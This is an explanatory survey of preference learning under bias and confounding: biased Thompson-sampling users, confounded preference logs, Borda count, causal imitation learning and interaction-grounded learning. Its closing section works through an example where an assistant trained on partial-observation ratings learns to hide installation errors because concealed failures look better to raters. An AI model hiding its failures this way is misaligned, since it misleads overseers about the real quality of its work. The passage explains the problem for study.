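Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses between options, where each choice either succeeds or fails. The user doesn't know the success rates at first but holds a belief about each one. They choose by *Thompson sampling*, which means they draw a random guess of each option's success rate from their current belief, pick the option with the highest guess, and update their belief after seeing the result. This reasoning is sound, but a biased user misperceives the results. The observer sees only which options the user picks.

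In the simplest case the bias is *static*, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the user believes. The user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option with true success rate μ then seems to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a user with u = 0.9 and v = 0.2 chooses repeatedly between two options with true success rates of 0.8 and 0.4. To this user, the first seems to succeed at a rate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the second at a rate of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48. An unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs, but whose options really succeed at rates of 0.76 and 0.48, has the same probability of choosing each option on the first turn. For either option, both users are equally likely to perceive a success, so their updated beliefs have the same distribution. The same argument applies to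 every later turn. The two users therefore produce the same distribution of choices over any number of turns, and no method that uses only the choices can tell them apart better than chance.

In this example, the bias shrinks the gap between the options from 0.4 to 0.28, but the better option still looks better. Other biases reverse the order. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, for example, true rates of 0.8 and 0.4 look like 0.40 and 0.60. The user will end up choosing the worse option, and an assistant that assumes their choices reflect their preferences will help them get more of it.

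The observer has this problem because it knows neither the bias nor the true success rates. In the simulations of Biechy and colleagues, trained classifiers that saw up to 800 choices identified biased users about 50% of the time, while an observer that could also see the real outcomes gradually identified them. Real outcomes help only if they are the right standard. If "success" means enjoying a meal, a user who perceives a success has arguably had one, and calling that perception biased would be a normative assumption.

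### How a bias can become a trap

Confirmation bias depends on beliefs, because people tend to discount evidence against what they already think. Biechy and colleagues model a user who always notices successes but becomes less likely to notice failures as their confidence in the option grows. In their main simulation, a user who expects an option to succeed at rate m notices a failure with probability (1 − m)².

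Suppose the user initially expects a success rate of 2/3, with a belief worth three observations. They notice the first failure with probability 1/9. If the first ten results all look like successes, the expected rate rises to 12/13 and the chance of noticing the next failure falls to 1/169. These chances shrink so fast that their sum is finite even over endless choices. The chance of trying another option also shrinks fast enough, as long as the user isn't too hopeful about the other options at the start. There is therefore a nonzero probability that the user chooses an inferior option forever and never notices a failure.

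Biechy and colleagues call this a *confirmation trap*. In a simulation with four options, the best had a success rate of 0.8, but 1,824 of 4,000 biased users became stuck on an option with a rate of 0.5. After 1,000 rounds the biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones. An observer who assumes no bias would think a stuck user had a firm preference.

### Exposing the bias by intervening

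An observer that can change the outcomes can test for confirmation bias by making one option fail several times in a row and watching what the user picks next. An unbiased user notices the failures and switches to another option, while a user with a strong confirmation bias sees them as successes and stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test works if the biased user starts out confident enough in the option. The starting confidence limits how low the chance of misclassifying a user can go, and a finite run of failures is enough to reach any target above that limit.

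In one simulation, the user initially expected an option to have a success rate of 0.83. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expected 0.23 and preferred other options, while a biased user who had noticed none of the failures expected 0.95. At that point the test classified 95% of users correctly, although the proof guaranteed this only after 260 failures. A gentler version lets users choose freely and makes the option fail only when they pick it. It took 27 rounds, but unbiased users had about 10 failures on average instead of 16, because they stopped choosing the option.

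The biased users in that simulation were extreme, initially noticing about one failure in 3,600. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias so that users initially noticed about one failure in nine, the gentler test had not reached the target accuracy after 600 rounds, while the forced version reached it after about 24.

The test can fail completely for a static bias. If v = 0, the user sometimes misses a success but never mistakes a failure for one. Both the biased user and their unbiased double then see every forced failure as a failure, so the observer can't tell them apart by forcing more failures. In the worked example, v is 0.2, so the biased user perceives a fifth of the forced failures as successes, while the unbiased user perceives none that way. The two are no longer exactly equivalent, but both would soon abandon the failing option for the other one. They would differ only in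 how quickly they left and how often they came back, and Biechy and colleagues have no result on how long an observer would need to detect this difference.

They also tried the test with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the observer. It did no better than chance when given only the record of choices, but classified 68% of users correctly after 256 rounds when also given the record of forced failures. Its confidence scores were more informative than its verdicts. At best, a randomly chosen biased user had a 92% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unbiased one.

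When the same model played the user, it reported every success correctly but sometimes reported a failure as a success. It did so more often when the option had a good track record, up to 35% of the time. The theory assumes this pattern, but the model still reported about two in three failures correctly, whereas a person kept in a trap misses nearly all of them. Nobody has yet run these tests on people.

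Biechy and colleagues don't know whether choices alone can reveal a confirmation bias, because their proof of equivalence covers only static biases. They also don't know which interventions would identify a static bias with v above 0. Watching many users who share an environment might help, because the group's behaviour could reveal the true success rates. But if the environments can vary in any way, a population of biased users can look like an unbiased population in different environments.

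Even where the test works, it would be hard to justify outside an experiment that participants have agreed to. Sixteen failures in a row would drive most people away from a real product, and Biechy and colleagues think systems should never fabricate outcomes. They suggest instead showing people real evidence against their beliefs, in low-stakes settings and with their consent. A user who stays with an option despite such evidence may be right about it, so the observer needs an independent way to check whether the user's belief is true.

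## What happens when a hidden factor shapes both the situation and the choice?

Suppose half of an assistant's users are medical experts. Half of all prompts are niche, such as questions about a rare drug interaction, and the rest are ordinary. The assistant always offers one technical reply and one plain one. Experts pick the technical reply 80% of the time and other users pick it 30% of the time, whatever the prompt. But experts write 90% of the niche prompts and only 10% of the ordinary ones.

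In the logs, people pick the technical reply after 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% of niche prompts and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35% of ordinary ones. An analyst who can't tell who the experts are might conclude that asking a niche question makes people want a technical reply. If the operator assigned prompts at random, experts would get half of the niche prompts and half of the ordinary ones, and people would pick the technical reply 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55% of the time for both kinds. The whole 40-point gap therefore comes from experts writing most of the niche prompts and few of the ordinary ones.

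The mistake does harm when someone writes a prompt that is unusual for people like them. Suppose a patient writes a niche prompt by copying a phrase from a doctor's letter. The assistant estimates a 75% chance that this patient wants the technical reply, but the real chance is 30%.

### The picks people would have made

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse this kind of log in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, using the *potential outcomes* framework from causal inference. In this framework, each person has a potential pick L(m) for every menu m, including menus they never see. L(m) is 1 if they would pick the first reply and 0 if they would pick the second. The log contains one pick per person, L, from the menu M they faced. The analyst wants the average of L(m) over everyone.

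Three conditions are enough to get it. *Consistency* means that the recorded pick is the person's potential pick for the recorded menu. It can fail if people favour the reply on the left and the log omits the positions, because one recorded menu then covers two different situations. *Unconfoundedness* means that people's potential picks are independent of which menu they faced. *Positivity* means that every menu has some chance of occurring. Then

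E[L(m)] = E[L(m) given M = m] = E[L given M = m]

The first step uses unconfoundedness, the second uses consistency, and positivity guarantees that the log contains the cases on the right. The average on the left, which describes a world where everyone faces menu m, therefore equals a share we can compute from the log.

In the example, unconfoundedness fails because the people who write niche prompts would pick technical replies more often from any menu. If the log records expertise, the conditions only have to hold separately among experts and among other users. For each kind of prompt, the analyst can then take the share of technical picks in each group and weight it by the group's size in the population, which gives 55% for both kinds. This requires overlap, meaning that each group writes both kinds of prompt. If experts wrote all the niche prompts and nothing else, the log would contain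 no evidence about what they pick after an ordinary one.

Taking log-odds converts these shares into differences in reward if people share a reward function, but not if their reward functions differ. At β = 1, the technical reply is worth 1.39 more than the plain one to experts and 0.85 less to everyone else, an average advantage of 0.27, whereas the log-odds of the 55% share are 0.20. Random assignment therefore gives the right share for the population but not the right average utility.

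### Predicting picks for new text

Overlap in the text's features, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call *latent overlap*, can replace literal overlap only if nothing else about the text affects the reward. If that holds, the analyst can predict the choice from a new menu by averaging over choices from old menus with the same features.

People's preferences depend on the prompt's features as well as the reply's. People want a summary to be more concise than a story, so a model that learned one ideal length for all replies would be wrong about both. Latent overlap is also hard to satisfy because it requires examples of every combination of features, and few replies are both complete and succinct. The model also has to learn the features from the text, and it may learn length or formatting that only correlates with what people like.

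Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much weak overlap harms reward models using UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores replies for truthfulness and instruction-following, among other qualities. They defined a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label pairs of replies. They then trained reward models on sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the two qualities from set to set. The training data included the text and the labels but not the scores.

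| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on pairs where the two qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Random guessing would be 50% accurate. A developer who tested only on similar pairs would hardly notice a problem, because accuracy on those pairs falls by less than two points. The third row is the realistic case, because the correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

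Only conflicting pairs, in which each reply is better on one quality, show how much each quality matters. When one reply is better on both, any positive weights predict the same winner. If the differences in the two scores follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at ρ = 0 and 14% at ρ = 0.9. More data would eventually make up for this shortage. The experiment also contains no confounding, since a formula supplied every label. Even at zero correlation, the models did about five points worse on conflicting pairs, probably because the replies in those pairs are closer in total reward and so harder to rank.

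### Two objectives and two kinds of prompt

Their second experiment links the prompt to the person. It uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which one part contains requests for help, with the more helpful reply labelled, and the other contains attempts to get harmful output, with the more harmless reply labelled. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) had added synthetic labels that apply each part's standard to the other.

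Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the user's objective as the hidden factor and varied how often it matched the type of prompt. At 50%, the two are unrelated. At 100%, users who value helpfulness only ask for help, and users who value harmlessness only probe for harm. They tested predictions of users' choices in the combinations that become rare as the match rate rises, such as a user who values helpfulness judging replies to a harmful request.

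They compared three models, all of which received the user's objective. The base model takes the objective as one more input. The multihead model first summarises the text without knowing the objective, then passes the summary to a separate scorer for each objective. The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the summary, and training penalises summaries that make the guess easy. These are the accuracies on mismatched examples:

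| Objective matches prompt type in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The better designs benefit from having a few mismatched examples in training. Without any, all three models score just below 55% on mismatched examples, and the most elaborate one does worst, though they still score 64% to 68% on matched ones. Discarding what the summary reveals about the prompt is also risky, because the type of prompt may really affect what a person wants, as it does when people ask for a summary or a story.

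This experiment makes the problem easier than usual, because the models are given each user's objective. Below 100%, a model with unlimited data could in principle learn what each kind of user prefers for each kind of prompt. When nobody has recorded the objective, more data only makes the wrong answer more precise, just as more logs would bring the analyst's estimates in the opening example closer to 75% and 35%.

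This kind of confounding can easily arise in real datasets. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), the person who labels the replies also wrote the prompt in both PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets built to capture diverse preferences. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies from 21 language models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) compares people who wrote nearly identical prompts, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Differences between people persisted in such comparisons, so something about the person affects the choice even when the prompt is nearly the same. A confounder must also affect which prompts people write, and religion very likely does.

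### Different tastes without confounding

Assigning prompts at random removes the confounding in the opening example, but the experts still want different replies from everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be who is judging, the standard they apply, the day of the week or a passing error. An unobserved confounder is hidden context that also affects the menu. Random assignment stops it from affecting the menu, but it still affects the choice.

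Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on a mixed group's choices ranks options by *Borda count* if every pair of options is equally likely to appear and the data are unlimited. Borda count is a voting rule that scores an option by the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

Suppose 60% of users rank a plain reply first, a technical one second and a joke last, while the other 40% rank the technical reply first, the joke second and the plain reply last. The plain reply beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.6. The technical reply loses to the plain one by 60 to 40 but always beats the joke, so its count is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. The model gives the technical reply the highest score, although most users prefer the plain one. If the operator had not offered the joke, the plain reply would have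 scored highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head.

The rule also gives people a reason to misreport. If the 60% claimed to prefer the joke to the technical reply, the technical reply's count would fall to 0.4 and the plain reply would win.

Borda count doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions assistant that can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a small nuisance, with a utility of −1, while everyone else gets a utility of 10. Mentioning the grant then has an average utility of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of the feedback opposes it. They prove that no method can always recover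 even the order of average utilities from comparisons of this kind. Recovering the order is possible if the hidden context shifts every option's utility by independent amounts with the same well-behaved distribution, but the grant example plainly doesn't meet that condition. They also point out that weighting by intensity isn't always better, since it gives more influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

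One proposed method has the reward model output a range of utilities for each reply instead of one number. A wide range suggests that an unrecorded factor matters. In one version trained on HH-RLHF, the text accounted for an estimated 89% of the variation in utility when the model was trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% on the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% on both. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Another version of the method, which scored each reply by the bottom end of its range, reduced this to 13%, with 66% accuracy on helpfulness compared with the ordinary model's 68%.

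A wide range doesn't show whether the hidden factor also affects the prompts, because the same range could appear in data from a perfect experiment. In HH-RLHF the factor does affect them, since the standard of judgement varies with the type of prompt.

Binary choices are also a poor way to discover what types of people are in a group. Suppose half the group ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as if everyone had answered at random. If each person makes only one comparison, no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. Full rankings can, because nobody in the divided group puts B first. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that binary comparisons can't in general identify hidden tastes when each user supplies limited data, even with infinitely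 many users, whereas rankings of three or more replies can.

### A brake light the learner can't see

Demonstrations have a similar problem when the expert knows something the learner doesn't. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) mentions physicians who use test results that never reach a model, and social workers who weigh what they heard on the phone. The problem arises when an unrecorded factor affects both the expert's action and how well it turns out.

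Bareinboim and colleagues describe a case where drones film cars on a highway and a learner tries to learn to drive from the footage. The car in front brakes half the time. The driver behind sees its brake light, which the footage doesn't show, and accelerates only when the light is off. The reward is a positive number α if the driver's choice suits the situation and 0 otherwise, so the driver always gets α.

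A learner that copies the driver sees acceleration half the time, with no visible pattern. It accelerates at random and earns α/2.

Inverse reinforcement learning does no better. The version that Bareinboim and colleagues analyse searches for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every candidate reward function, which requires estimating how each policy would perform. Every acceleration and every decision to hold back in the footage turned out well, so the learner calculates that any policy would earn α. It may settle on always accelerating, which in practice also earns only α/2.

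The footage misleads the learner just as the clinic's records misled the analyst. As *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains, selecting cases with a given action also changes the mix of hidden conditions. Here, every acceleration comes from a moment when the light was off.

The inferred preferences are wrong as well. The driver cares a great deal whether to accelerate or not, and never makes a mistake. But an observer who applies the softmax rule without a record of the light sees the driver accelerate half the time in what look like identical situations, and infers that the driver doesn't care either way. With a record of the light, the observer would infer a strong preference in each situation from the same actions.

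Inverse reinforcement learning succeeds in another version of the example, where accelerating is always best and the driver does it 90% of the time, failing otherwise through random error. Copying the driver earns 0.9α. Inverse reinforcement learning infers that accelerating is better and earns the full α, which is more than the driver earns.

Bareinboim and colleagues also give a condition under which copying works despite hidden factors. For each action, either the learner's inputs must block every path through which a common cause links the action to the outcome, or the learner's later actions must remove the action's effect on the outcome. Footage of the brake light would satisfy the first requirement. The second can hold if a later manoeuvre always corrects an earlier mistake.

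Giving the learner more inputs can make its performance worse. Suppose one hidden factor affects the action, another affects the outcome, and both affect some recorded variable. The two factors are unrelated overall, but they become related among cases with the same value of that variable, so a learner that uses the variable picks up a false association. In simulations with 10,000 random models for each of several causal graphs, choosing inputs by the condition kept the average gap from the expert at about 0.05% or less wherever copying was possible. Using every available input, or only the recorded ones that the expert used, led to average gaps of up to 0.27%. These averages are small, but the loss can be large in a particular case, as the highway example shows.

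### What each remedy assumes

*Random assignment* needs the fewest assumptions about hidden factors, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call it the gold standard. It still assumes that people judge replies to an assigned prompt as they would judge replies to a prompt of their own. Someone with no reason to ask about a drug interaction might pick whichever reply sounds more learned. The operator can instead let people write their own prompts and randomise only the replies. People then keep their own reasons for asking, but the operator can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the person.

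The 75% in the logs is enough to forecast what the people who now write niche prompts will pick, so that forecast doesn't need random assignment. A system that chooses its own menus creates further problems, and even PRISM has some of them. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that the model a participant rated highest in the first turn supplied all the replies in later turns.

Adjusting for *measured covariates* works if the log records every factor that affects both menu and choice. PRISM's participants completed a survey about their background, values and experience with language models before they wrote any prompts. This is a much better record than most logs have, but even small errors in a survey can make the adjustment much less effective. Suppose a survey in the opening example classifies 80% of experts and 80% of other users correctly. Adjusting for its answers gives 72% for niche prompts and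 38% for ordinary ones. The gap shrinks only from 40 points to 33, because most of the experts the survey misses write niche prompts.

PRISM asked the models to keep replies under 50 words so that length would not distort the ratings. This protects comparisons of other features, but we can learn little from the data about how long people want replies to be.

*Proxy variables* are imperfect measures of the hidden factor. The analyst can correct for their errors if the error rates are known. In the same example, the survey labels the writers of 74% of niche prompts as experts. If the analyst knows that the survey is right 80% of the time, the true share e must satisfy 0.8e + 0.2(1 − e) = 0.74, so e = 0.9. The same reasoning recovers the two groups' rates of 80% and 30%, and the gap disappears.

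The calculation divides by 0.8 − 0.2. If the survey were right only half the time, its answers would contain no information about expertise, and the calculation would divide by zero. The requirement that the divisor not be zero is a simple case of the invertibility condition that proxy methods need. An analyst who doesn't know the survey's accuracy can sometimes use a second proxy with independent errors instead. But a survey with only two answers couldn't separate three levels of expertise, and an analyst who has never observed the hidden factor may not know how many levels it has.

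Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, apply the idea to sequences of decisions, using recorded parts of each sequence as proxies for the hidden context. They describe the invertibility conditions as mild. Their method also needs a record of the rewards, which someone trying to infer preferences doesn't have.

An *instrument* is something that changes the menu, is unrelated to the hidden factors, and affects the choice only through the menu. Suppose the app shows a random half of users a suggested niche question, and this raises the share of niche prompts from 50% to 70%. If niche prompts really made people 40 points more likely to pick technical replies, the share of technical picks would rise by 0.2 × 40 = 8 points. In the example it stays at 55%, so the estimated effect is 0/0.2 = 0. The analyst doesn't need to know who the experts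 are. But the estimate applies only to users whose prompts the suggestion changes, and it fails if the suggestion itself makes users want a technical answer.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that instructions to discuss values or controversial subjects strongly affected the topics participants chose, so changing what people write about is feasible. It is harder to find an intervention that changes nothing else. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes randomly assigning each reply a template that fixes its format, to separate the reply's quality from its surface features. But people may like or dislike a format for its own sake. The template would then affect their choices directly, and the estimate would include the influence it is meant to remove.

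For demonstrations, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes things that only the expert sees, such as the brake light, from noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees. It handles the noise by using the earlier part of each demonstration as an instrument. The earlier part affects the present state, but it is a valid instrument only if it is unrelated to the noise affecting the present action, so noise that persists for too long would make it invalid. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) allows hidden factors to affect actions over several time steps and gives a test for finding a valid instrument. The test relies on the paper's model of how the data arose, so it replaces one assumption with another that may be easier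 to defend.

When none of these assumptions is believable, we can still put *bounds* on the effect. In the log, people who wrote niche prompts picked the technical reply 75% of the time. Nobody knows what the other half would have picked after a niche prompt, so if everyone wrote one, the share picking the technical reply could be anywhere from 37.5% to 87.5%. For ordinary prompts, the range is 17.5% to 67.5%. The effect of a niche prompt therefore lies between −30 and +70 percentage points.

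That range is too wide to be much use, but two weak assumptions narrow it. If people who write niche prompts are at least as keen on technical replies as everyone else, whichever prompt they face, the effect is at most 40 points, which is the gap in the log. If a niche prompt also never makes anyone less keen on a technical reply, the effect is between 0 and 40 points.

The highway footage also gives bounds. Accelerating went well in the half of cases where the driver did it, but the footage doesn't show what would have happened in the other half. A policy of always accelerating could therefore earn anything from α/2 to α. The true value is α/2, and calculating the range would at least have shown that the learner might do half as well as the driver.

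## What must be assumed about how feedback reflects utility?

Drawing menus at random removes hidden common causes, but it doesn't show how a person's response to a menu reflects their utility. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites one study in which people reading news online clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time, and another in which older users clicked more than three times as often as younger ones. A click is therefore an imperfect measurement of utility. Inferring utility from clicks requires assumptions about what else affects them, such as the person's habits or how much of the outcome they saw.

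### Feedback as a choice

When someone switches a robot off, they could have left it running. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat this as a choice between two outcomes, one where the robot stops and one where it carries on. Many other kinds of feedback fit the same pattern. To interpret them, the robot needs to know the *choice set* C, which contains every response the person could have given, and the *grounding function* ψ, which maps each response to the robot behaviour it stands for. The softmax rule then gives the probability of response c:

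P(c from C) = exp(β u(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β u(ψ(x))), where the sum runs over every response x in C.

If a response could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their average utility.

| Feedback | What the person could have done | What the response stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Stopping there, or finishing the plan |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Push it in any direction | The planned path, bent to fit the push |
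| Giving an instruction | Give any instruction the robot understands | Any behaviour that obeys the instruction |
| Praising or punishing | Praise or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |

The proxy rewards of inverse reward design fit the formula too, with the behaviour each one produces in training as its grounding.

The last row of the table shows why the grounding matters. Suppose a reply is worth 2 to a person, and β = 1. They praise it 73% of the time if they expected a reply worth 1, but 27% of the time if they expected one worth 3. An assistant that doesn't know what people expected can't tell whether they praised a reply because it was good or because it was better than they expected.

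The choice set matters just as much. The instruction "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have said so. The robot can make this inference only if it knows what else the person might have said. When the feedback is a comparison, the options are on the screen, but for most other feedback the robot has to guess them.

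*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy packaging.

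Recording the wrong choice set can reverse the inference. Suppose a person is equally likely to like or dislike length, and each step up in length raises a reply's utility by 1 if they like it and lowers it by 1 if they don't. An app offers them a one-line reply and a short one, and they pick the short one. With β = 1, this choice raises the probability that they like length from 0.5 to 0.73. But if the app wrongly logs the alternative as a long reply, the same choice lowers the probability to 0.27.

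In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, when the robot assumed the wrong choice set, it typically lost nothing, because its best plan stayed the same. The worst losses came when the assumed set only partly overlapped with the person's actual set and the actual set lacked the best option. In one case, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of these crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, so it learned badly wrong rewards. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the errors cancel on average if the person would respond the same way from either set and the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few, so designers who always err in one direction can't rely on this result.

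Jeon and colleagues point out that the kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative. If someone chooses to switch a robot off rather than correct it, that suggests a correction wouldn't have been enough.

### When nobody knows what the signal means

Reward-rational choice assumes that the robot knows what each response stands for. But a smart speaker may not know whether a particular user's grunt means approval or annoyance. *Interaction-grounded learning* is the problem of learning to please someone without knowing in advance what their feedback means. At each step the learner sees a context x, such as a prompt and who wrote it, takes an action a, such as sending a reply, and observes feedback y. It never sees the latent reward r, which in the simplest version is 1 if the person is satisfied and 0 if not. Here θ determines how likely each action is to satisfy the person in each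 context.

The learner can't succeed without some assumption about how y depends on r. If the meaning of a grunt could change freely with the context and the reply, any pattern of grunts would fit any θ. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme case in which the feedback only repeats the context and the action, so the learner gets no new information.

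Researchers have tried three assumptions, each of which removes some arrows into the feedback:

| Source | Given the latent reward, feedback may also depend on | What this means for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* | Nothing else | Everyone shows satisfaction in the same way, whatever the reply |
| Xie and colleagues (2022) | The action | Long and short replies can draw different responses, but all users respond alike |
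| Maghakian and colleagues | The context, including the user | Users differ, but each user responds to all replies in the same way |

Each assumption determines which responses the learner can validly compare. If feedback on long replies means something different from feedback on short ones, the learner can still compare responses to long replies in different contexts. If the meaning differs between users, it can compare one user's responses to different replies. If the meaning can vary in any way with both the reply and the user, no comparison is valid, and Maghakian and colleagues describe that version of the problem as intractable.

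### Telling satisfied from dissatisfied

Even the strictest of these assumptions leaves two opposite possibilities. Suppose an assistant can write in four styles, and in any context exactly one satisfies the person. The person says "oh" after 90% of satisfying replies and 20% of the others, and "hm" the rest of the time. If the assistant picks styles at random, it satisfies the person 25% of the time and hears "oh" after 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 37.5% of replies.

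Swapping "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" gives a second world in which three of the four styles satisfy the person, who says "oh" after 20% of satisfying replies and 90% of the others. Every style in every context gets an "oh" as often as before, so the two worlds are observationally equivalent. An assistant that hears "oh" 90% of the time can't tell whether all of its replies satisfy the person or none do. The same problem arises when the planner is unknown and we can't tell what someone wants from its exact opposite.

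The 2021 paper adds the assumption that random actions usually fail. Its method searches for a policy together with a *decoder*, which scores each response between 0 and 1 as a sign of satisfaction. It chooses the pair whose average score exceeds the average score of random actions by the most. If feedback depends only on the latent reward, that difference equals

(V(policy) − V(random)) × (average score when satisfied − average score when not),

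where V is the share of replies that satisfy the person. In the first world, treating "oh" as satisfaction and always using the right style gives (1 − 0.25) × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.525. Treating "hm" as satisfaction and always avoiding the right style gives (0 − 0.25) × (0.1 − 0.8) = 0.175. The method therefore chooses correctly, because there is more room to improve on random replies than to do worse.

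With only two styles, one of which satisfies the person, both products are 0.35 and the method can't choose. If random replies already satisfied people 75% of the time, the order of the products would reverse and the assistant would learn to displease them. The assumption is therefore risky for an assistant that is already good, and we can't tell from the feedback whether it holds.

### Digits, brain signals and clicks

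In the 2021 paper's main experiment, the learner had to name handwritten digits. After each guess it saw a picture of a 1 if it was right and a 0 if it was wrong, without being told which meant which. After 60,000 examples, it named 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for a learner that saw the rewards and 91% for one trained on the correct labels.

Xie and colleagues show that sorting the pictures into groups can fail, although it would have worked in this experiment. Suppose a 7 means "right" and any other digit, drawn at random, means "wrong". Random guesses are right one time in ten, so all ten digits appear equally often, just as they would if a 3 meant "right". To tell which digit means "right", the learner has to notice how the pictures change with its actions.

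The 2022 paper covers a case where the feedback also contains the action. In a simulation, a person thinks of the number 7, 8 or 9, and a computer guesses it from their brain activity and displays its guess. The feedback is the person's brain activity, which reflects both the number they see and their judgment of whether it is right. The 2021 method did no better than chance (33%). The new method, which learns a separate decoder for each action, was right 89% of the time with 1% noise and 64% of the time with 10% noise. The signals came from a simulator built on real brain scans, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with a live participant.

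Maghakian and colleagues' method predicts which item a user saw from their response. If a user responds in the same way to any items that satisfy them equally, the response can reveal the item only through satisfaction. Suppose a site shows one of ten articles at random, and a user comments only on the two they enjoy. If the user comments, the probability of each of those two articles rises from 10% to 50%. If the user doesn't comment, the probability of each of the other eight rises only to 12.5%. The method infers a strong reaction whenever the probability of the article shown more than doubles. It works equally well for a user who comments on everything except the articles they enjoy. It assumes that strong reactions are rare and that the response reveals them perfectly.

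A strong reaction can also express anger. In a test on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, a version of the method that treated every strong reaction as satisfaction increased dislikes by about a third compared with the existing system. A version that also allowed for dissatisfaction, and used a signal known to be negative, showed no clear difference from the existing system, which used a reward that engineers had tuned by hand. This second version also got more clicks and fewer dislikes than a system trained to maximise clicks.

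Nobody could observe satisfaction in the real product, so the researchers counted more clicks and likes and fewer dislikes as success. This is reasonable for likes and dislikes, but it assumes the signals have their usual meanings, which the method is supposed to infer.

Later work has improved the methods more than it has justified their assumptions. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) provides guarantees for feedback that depends on the user, and *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to multi-step tasks with a reward at the end. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) searches for a decoder that makes the feedback as independent as possible of the context and action. This method handles noisy signals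 better, but it imposes the independence assumption without testing it. Hu, Farnia and Leung note that the assumption may fail if the noise varies with the context or action.

### Raters who see only part of the outcome

People often judge an assistant's work without seeing all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and applies the softmax rule to the value they expect under that belief. The belief acts as the grounding function. A standard reward model omits this belief, so it learns how good the work looks to the rater rather than its actual quality.

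Suppose an assistant tries to install a program, and half of its attempts succeed. It can leave error messages in the log or hide them. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 4 | Success message | 4 |
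| Failed, error visible | −2 | Error message | −2 |
| Failed, error hidden | −4 | Nothing | −1 |
| Never tried | 0 | Nothing | −1 |

Trying with errors visible is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average, and trying with errors hidden is worth 0. But hiding errors looks worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 to the rater, so a system trained on these ratings learns to hide them. If the rater thought an empty log was more likely than not to conceal a failure, hiding errors would no longer give the system an advantage.

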